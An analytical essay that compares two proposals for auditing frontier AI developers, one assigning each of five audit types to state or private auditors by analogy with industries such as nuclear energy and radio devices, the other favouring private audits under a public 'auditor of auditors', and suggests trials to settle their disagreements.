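An attack on a nuclear plant's computers could cause a catastrophe, and the law restricts who may know how the plant defends them. Independence therefore matters more than saving money, so only public bodies and auditors they appoint are suitable. The industry has few companies, so officials can handle the audits even if they work more slowly than a private firm would. Public concern also makes it easier for an agency to get the budget it needs. A public body fits best, and the United States uses one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects evidence alongside the plants' own staff, judges it, and checks the work of any other auditors. Developing the audit is the only stage open to all four kinds of auditor.

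A faulty radio transmitter does comparatively little harm. The standards are mature, with only 5% still under development, and auditors can apply them without long trials. The choice of who tests therefore depends on efficiency, and manufacturers make too many different devices for officials to test them all. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while the state only writes the rules and checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that the state's role takes about eight federal employees, seven at the Federal Communications Commission and one at NIST.

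Some of the study's ratings for radio devices don't follow its own rules. By its cut-offs, market concentration and the length of the standards should both be rated medium. The sensitivity of the information is rated as high as that of a nuclear plant's defenses, although the main text describes it as less sensitive. The reason given for that rating mentions avionics and seems to come from the aviation entry. These corrections roughly cancel out, so the contrast remains, but a difference of a few tenths between two regimes shouldn't be given much weight.

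Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardized. Radio devices meet both conditions, but most tests of frontier models meet neither.

### One model, five audits

The procedure is more useful when a government applies it to one kind of audit at a time, because some kinds of frontier model audit are riskier than others. Stein and colleagues distinguish five kinds. For all five, they expect state bodies, private auditors and developers to develop the audit together, because methods are not yet settled. They also give a state body a part in judging the evidence in each case. The kinds differ mainly in who collects that evidence.

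| Audit | Who collects the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Private auditors | Mature methods, and a leak would do the public little harm |
| Security | Private auditors, with a state body for the sensitive parts | Mature methods, but a list of weaknesses would help a thief |
| Benchmarks | Private auditors or the developer | Automated tests that need only black-box access |
| Adversarial tests | A state body with specialists it appoints | Rare skills, no standard method and hazardous results |
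| Systemic impact | A state body with outside researchers | No standard method, and the harm falls on third parties |

Before a developer releases a new language model, a governance audit would examine who can approve the release, which risks the company has listed and how likely it thinks they are, and what staff would do in an emergency. It could also cover where the training data came from. Compliance auditors do similar work in many industries, so private firms could do it, as long as the state accredits them and penalizes bad ones.

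In a security audit, specialists try to break into the systems that hold the model's weights, inspect the buildings and check how the company would respond to a theft. This is also an established trade. But the audit report lists the security weaknesses of a company that hostile states would like to steal from, so Stein and colleagues would keep some security audits out of the private market.

The polling-place test is a benchmark that an auditor can run with only an ordinary account. Little of it is secret apart from the questions, and competition among private firms might produce better tests. The state would decide whether the error rate is acceptable and whether the auditor counted properly.

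Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires biologists as well as engineers, the methods keep changing and the results are hazardous. Stein and colleagues suggest using a joint team of officials, state-appointed experts and senior staff from the developer, and compare this arrangement with those in aviation and nuclear energy.

This reasoning can conflict with the general advice to leave black-box tests to private firms, because a biologist with an ordinary account may find prompts as hazardous as any a white-box tester would find. It is better to divide the work by how critical each test is, which would put this black-box work under the state too.

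Systemic impact covers what happens when many people use the model. For the polling-place error, researchers might study whether voters who receive a false address go there without checking, and whether fewer people vote where the error is common. They would need social scientists and anonymized usage records, and some of the methods don't exist yet.

Current practice differs from this allocation mostly in who makes the judgment. The British institute already collects evidence from adversarial tests, but developers don't have to accept its judgment. In Illinois, the developer will hire an auditor to judge whether it followed its own safety plan, and the state may only read the report.

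### Does the division work in those industries?

Stein and colleagues describe who audits whom in each industry but did not measure whether the audits prevent harm, so a bad arrangement counts as much as a good one. They assume, based on a theory of how organizations work, that an arrangement works well when the auditor's strengths match the industry's demands. Their table lists credit ratings last, as an ordinary low-risk case for private auditors, although careless ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Their example of the possible harm is a technical failure at a large bank, which has little to do with a wrong rating. They classify aviation as an industry in which the state does everything, although the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

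The pattern in the table may also partly reflect reverse causation. Stein and colleagues judge how sensitive information is by how strictly the government classifies it, but a government that runs its own inspections may well classify more. If so, state control raises the sensitivity score that is supposed to explain it.

Some of the study's proxies are weak. It uses Google News results to measure public concern, and "cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million results while "cybersecurity power grid" returned about 50,000. The public surely doesn't care hundreds of times more about one than the other, so the difference probably comes from how the search engine handles the wording. The study also rates the possible harm from medical software as high, based on an event with limited impact and a less than 5% chance of happening. Its own rules would rate that harm as low, which would reduce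 medical software's average from 2.29 to 2.0.

The researchers briefly compared the American regimes with their European and British counterparts and found no major differences, though the American rules were slightly more liberal in most industries. They say that politics and history also shaped each regime, and they call for research that tests cause and effect, which a study of nine cases could not do.

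Stein and colleagues give civil-society and academic auditors no category of their own, because their interest was in audits that the law requires. They suggest that such groups could count as auditors appointed by a public body, and that the results would be similar. That works for a university team with a contract to test for cyberattacks. But the main thing outsiders offer is that nobody appoints them, so they can do audits that no agency has asked for, such as *Gender Shades*.

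### Private execution, public oversight

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended that audits of frontier developers be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", including the sensitive audits that Stein and colleagues would give to a state body.

One reason to use private auditors instead of government ones is speed. Developers change their models and the software around them constantly, and most governments adapt slowly. Another is specialization, since auditors need deep technical skills and long access to a company's internal systems, and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people with those skills. The last reason is to avoid concentrating power. A government already makes the laws on AI, enforces them and runs national security policy. If it also did the audits, a single institution would control nearly all oversight of the technology. Private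 auditors would have different incentives and would at least make different mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues reject a purely private system too. They want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the organizations, and punish negligent or misleading audits. For most of this work they propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies. It would stay outside the civil service so that it could pay competitive salaries, but the government would have to approve its standards. It could check an audit by repeating it with the same access, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could capture it. A significant share of the board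 would come from outside both the AI industry and the audit industry.

Some of the people listed on the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for the private work. Robert Trager, one of the five researchers behind the 2024 comparison, is also listed. Being listed does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

It has become harder to argue that governments lack the specialists to test models since the taskforce in London started hiring. Brundage and colleagues themselves credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Britain's institute has since kept pace with models as capable as Mythos Preview. The American center lost two directors within months, so keeping experts can be difficult, but the difficulty seems to depend more on the country than on government in general.

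The argument about power is stronger, and none of Stein and colleagues' seven factors covers it. They ask whether an auditor is independent of the company and treat public bodies as fairly independent of it, while acknowledging that politicians can influence those bodies. If three or four accredited groups had also been examining the leading models in 2026, the public would still have learned something about those models after the American center stopped publishing. But private auditors spread power only if there are several good ones. If developers relied on METR for most of the difficult work, one private organization would hold much of the power.

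### Where the two proposals part ways

Neither group wants the state to do everything, and both accept private audits of governance. They also agree about the extreme case. Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance is meant to catch deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They think government involvement at that level is "likely necessary" for legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information. The groups disagree about the next few years, and about dangerous abilities in particular. Their disagreement rests on four premises.

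For the most critical tests, Stein and colleagues take nuclear energy and aviation as their models. Brundage and colleagues also draw on aviation, but they find the richest comparison in financial auditing, which has one of the two lowest averages among the nine regimes. They borrow its institutions more than its view of risk. Auditors show that outsiders can read a company's most sensitive records and report on them in a standard form. But auditors are much worse at catching fraud, as Brundage and colleagues admit, and a developer that hides a dangerous result is more like a fraudulent company than a careless one.

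The two proposals also differ on how far rules can make a private auditor independent. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the developer, require waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer, and limit how much an audit firm earns from one client. They would prefer that developers not pay their auditors directly, and hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but they require an end to direct payment only from the third of their four levels. Stein and colleagues would not let a developer choose the auditor for any critical test. They don't object to private auditors as such, so if a public body appointed and paid private teams, the two proposals would be much alike for most tests that involve no classified information.

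A third difference is whether public bodies or private auditors go first. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medicine and parts of cybersecurity, public bodies had access to companies' information for years and learned from it. They could then write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors gradually took on more of the work. Brundage and colleagues would begin with private auditors and bring the state in at the top. That could leave officials unable to judge the work they oversee, so that they approve it without real scrutiny. But if models change faster than any agency can learn, officials may never have a settled method to hand over.

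The last premise is that an audit of a developer can be split into parts. Stein and colleagues give each part to whoever suits it best. Brundage and colleagues warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which every finding about a part is correct but the conclusion about the company is wrong. An auditor may clear the public chatbot while engineers use an internal version with wider permissions and fewer filters, or a laboratory may test a model days before the developer connects it to a new tool. They therefore want one lead auditor to follow the whole company, hire specialists and take responsibility for the overall result. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their proposal, because it happened during an internal test, which an audit of released products would not have covered. Under Stein and colleagues' scheme, the state body could put the parts together, since it helps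 judge all of them, but it would have to know the company about as well as a lead auditor would.

### What would settle it

Researchers could test some of these premises fairly cheaply. A government could plant a few flaws in a model, then give its own institute and an accredited private team the same access and the same deadline. The team that found more of the flaws would be more skilled, at least at finding that kind of flaw. Brundage and colleagues already want to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and a government institute could take part in such a comparison.

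Skill and independence need separate tests. The trial with Gujarat's factories compared private auditors only with other private auditors, so it didn't show how officials would compare. A trial for AI could compare auditors picked by the developer, auditors picked by a public body, and government officials. The results would be rough because there are so few developers, so it would make sense to include companies that build products on frontier models. If the officials and the auditors picked by a public body did equally well, there would be little reason to insist on officials except where the work needs classified information.

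The useful figures on speed are how many days pass between the handover of a model and the report on it, and how many of a government's technical testers remain after two or three years. Institutes could publish both without revealing anything sensitive. The figures for Britain and the United States would probably differ, which would help show whether the problem lies with governments in general or with particular ones.

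Evidence about power is harder to collect, because suppressed findings leave few traces. It would help if every tester, public or private, had to register each test beforehand and later report whether it had published the result and, if not, who had objected. After a few years, anyone could compare how often ministers and companies had withheld reports.

After each serious incident, investigators could also check which of the five audits would have caught the problem. If one of them usually would have, a government can safely divide the work among specialists. If the cause was usually a combination that no single audit covered, such as a safe model running with unsafe permissions, a private lead auditor or an official has to be responsible for assessing the whole company.
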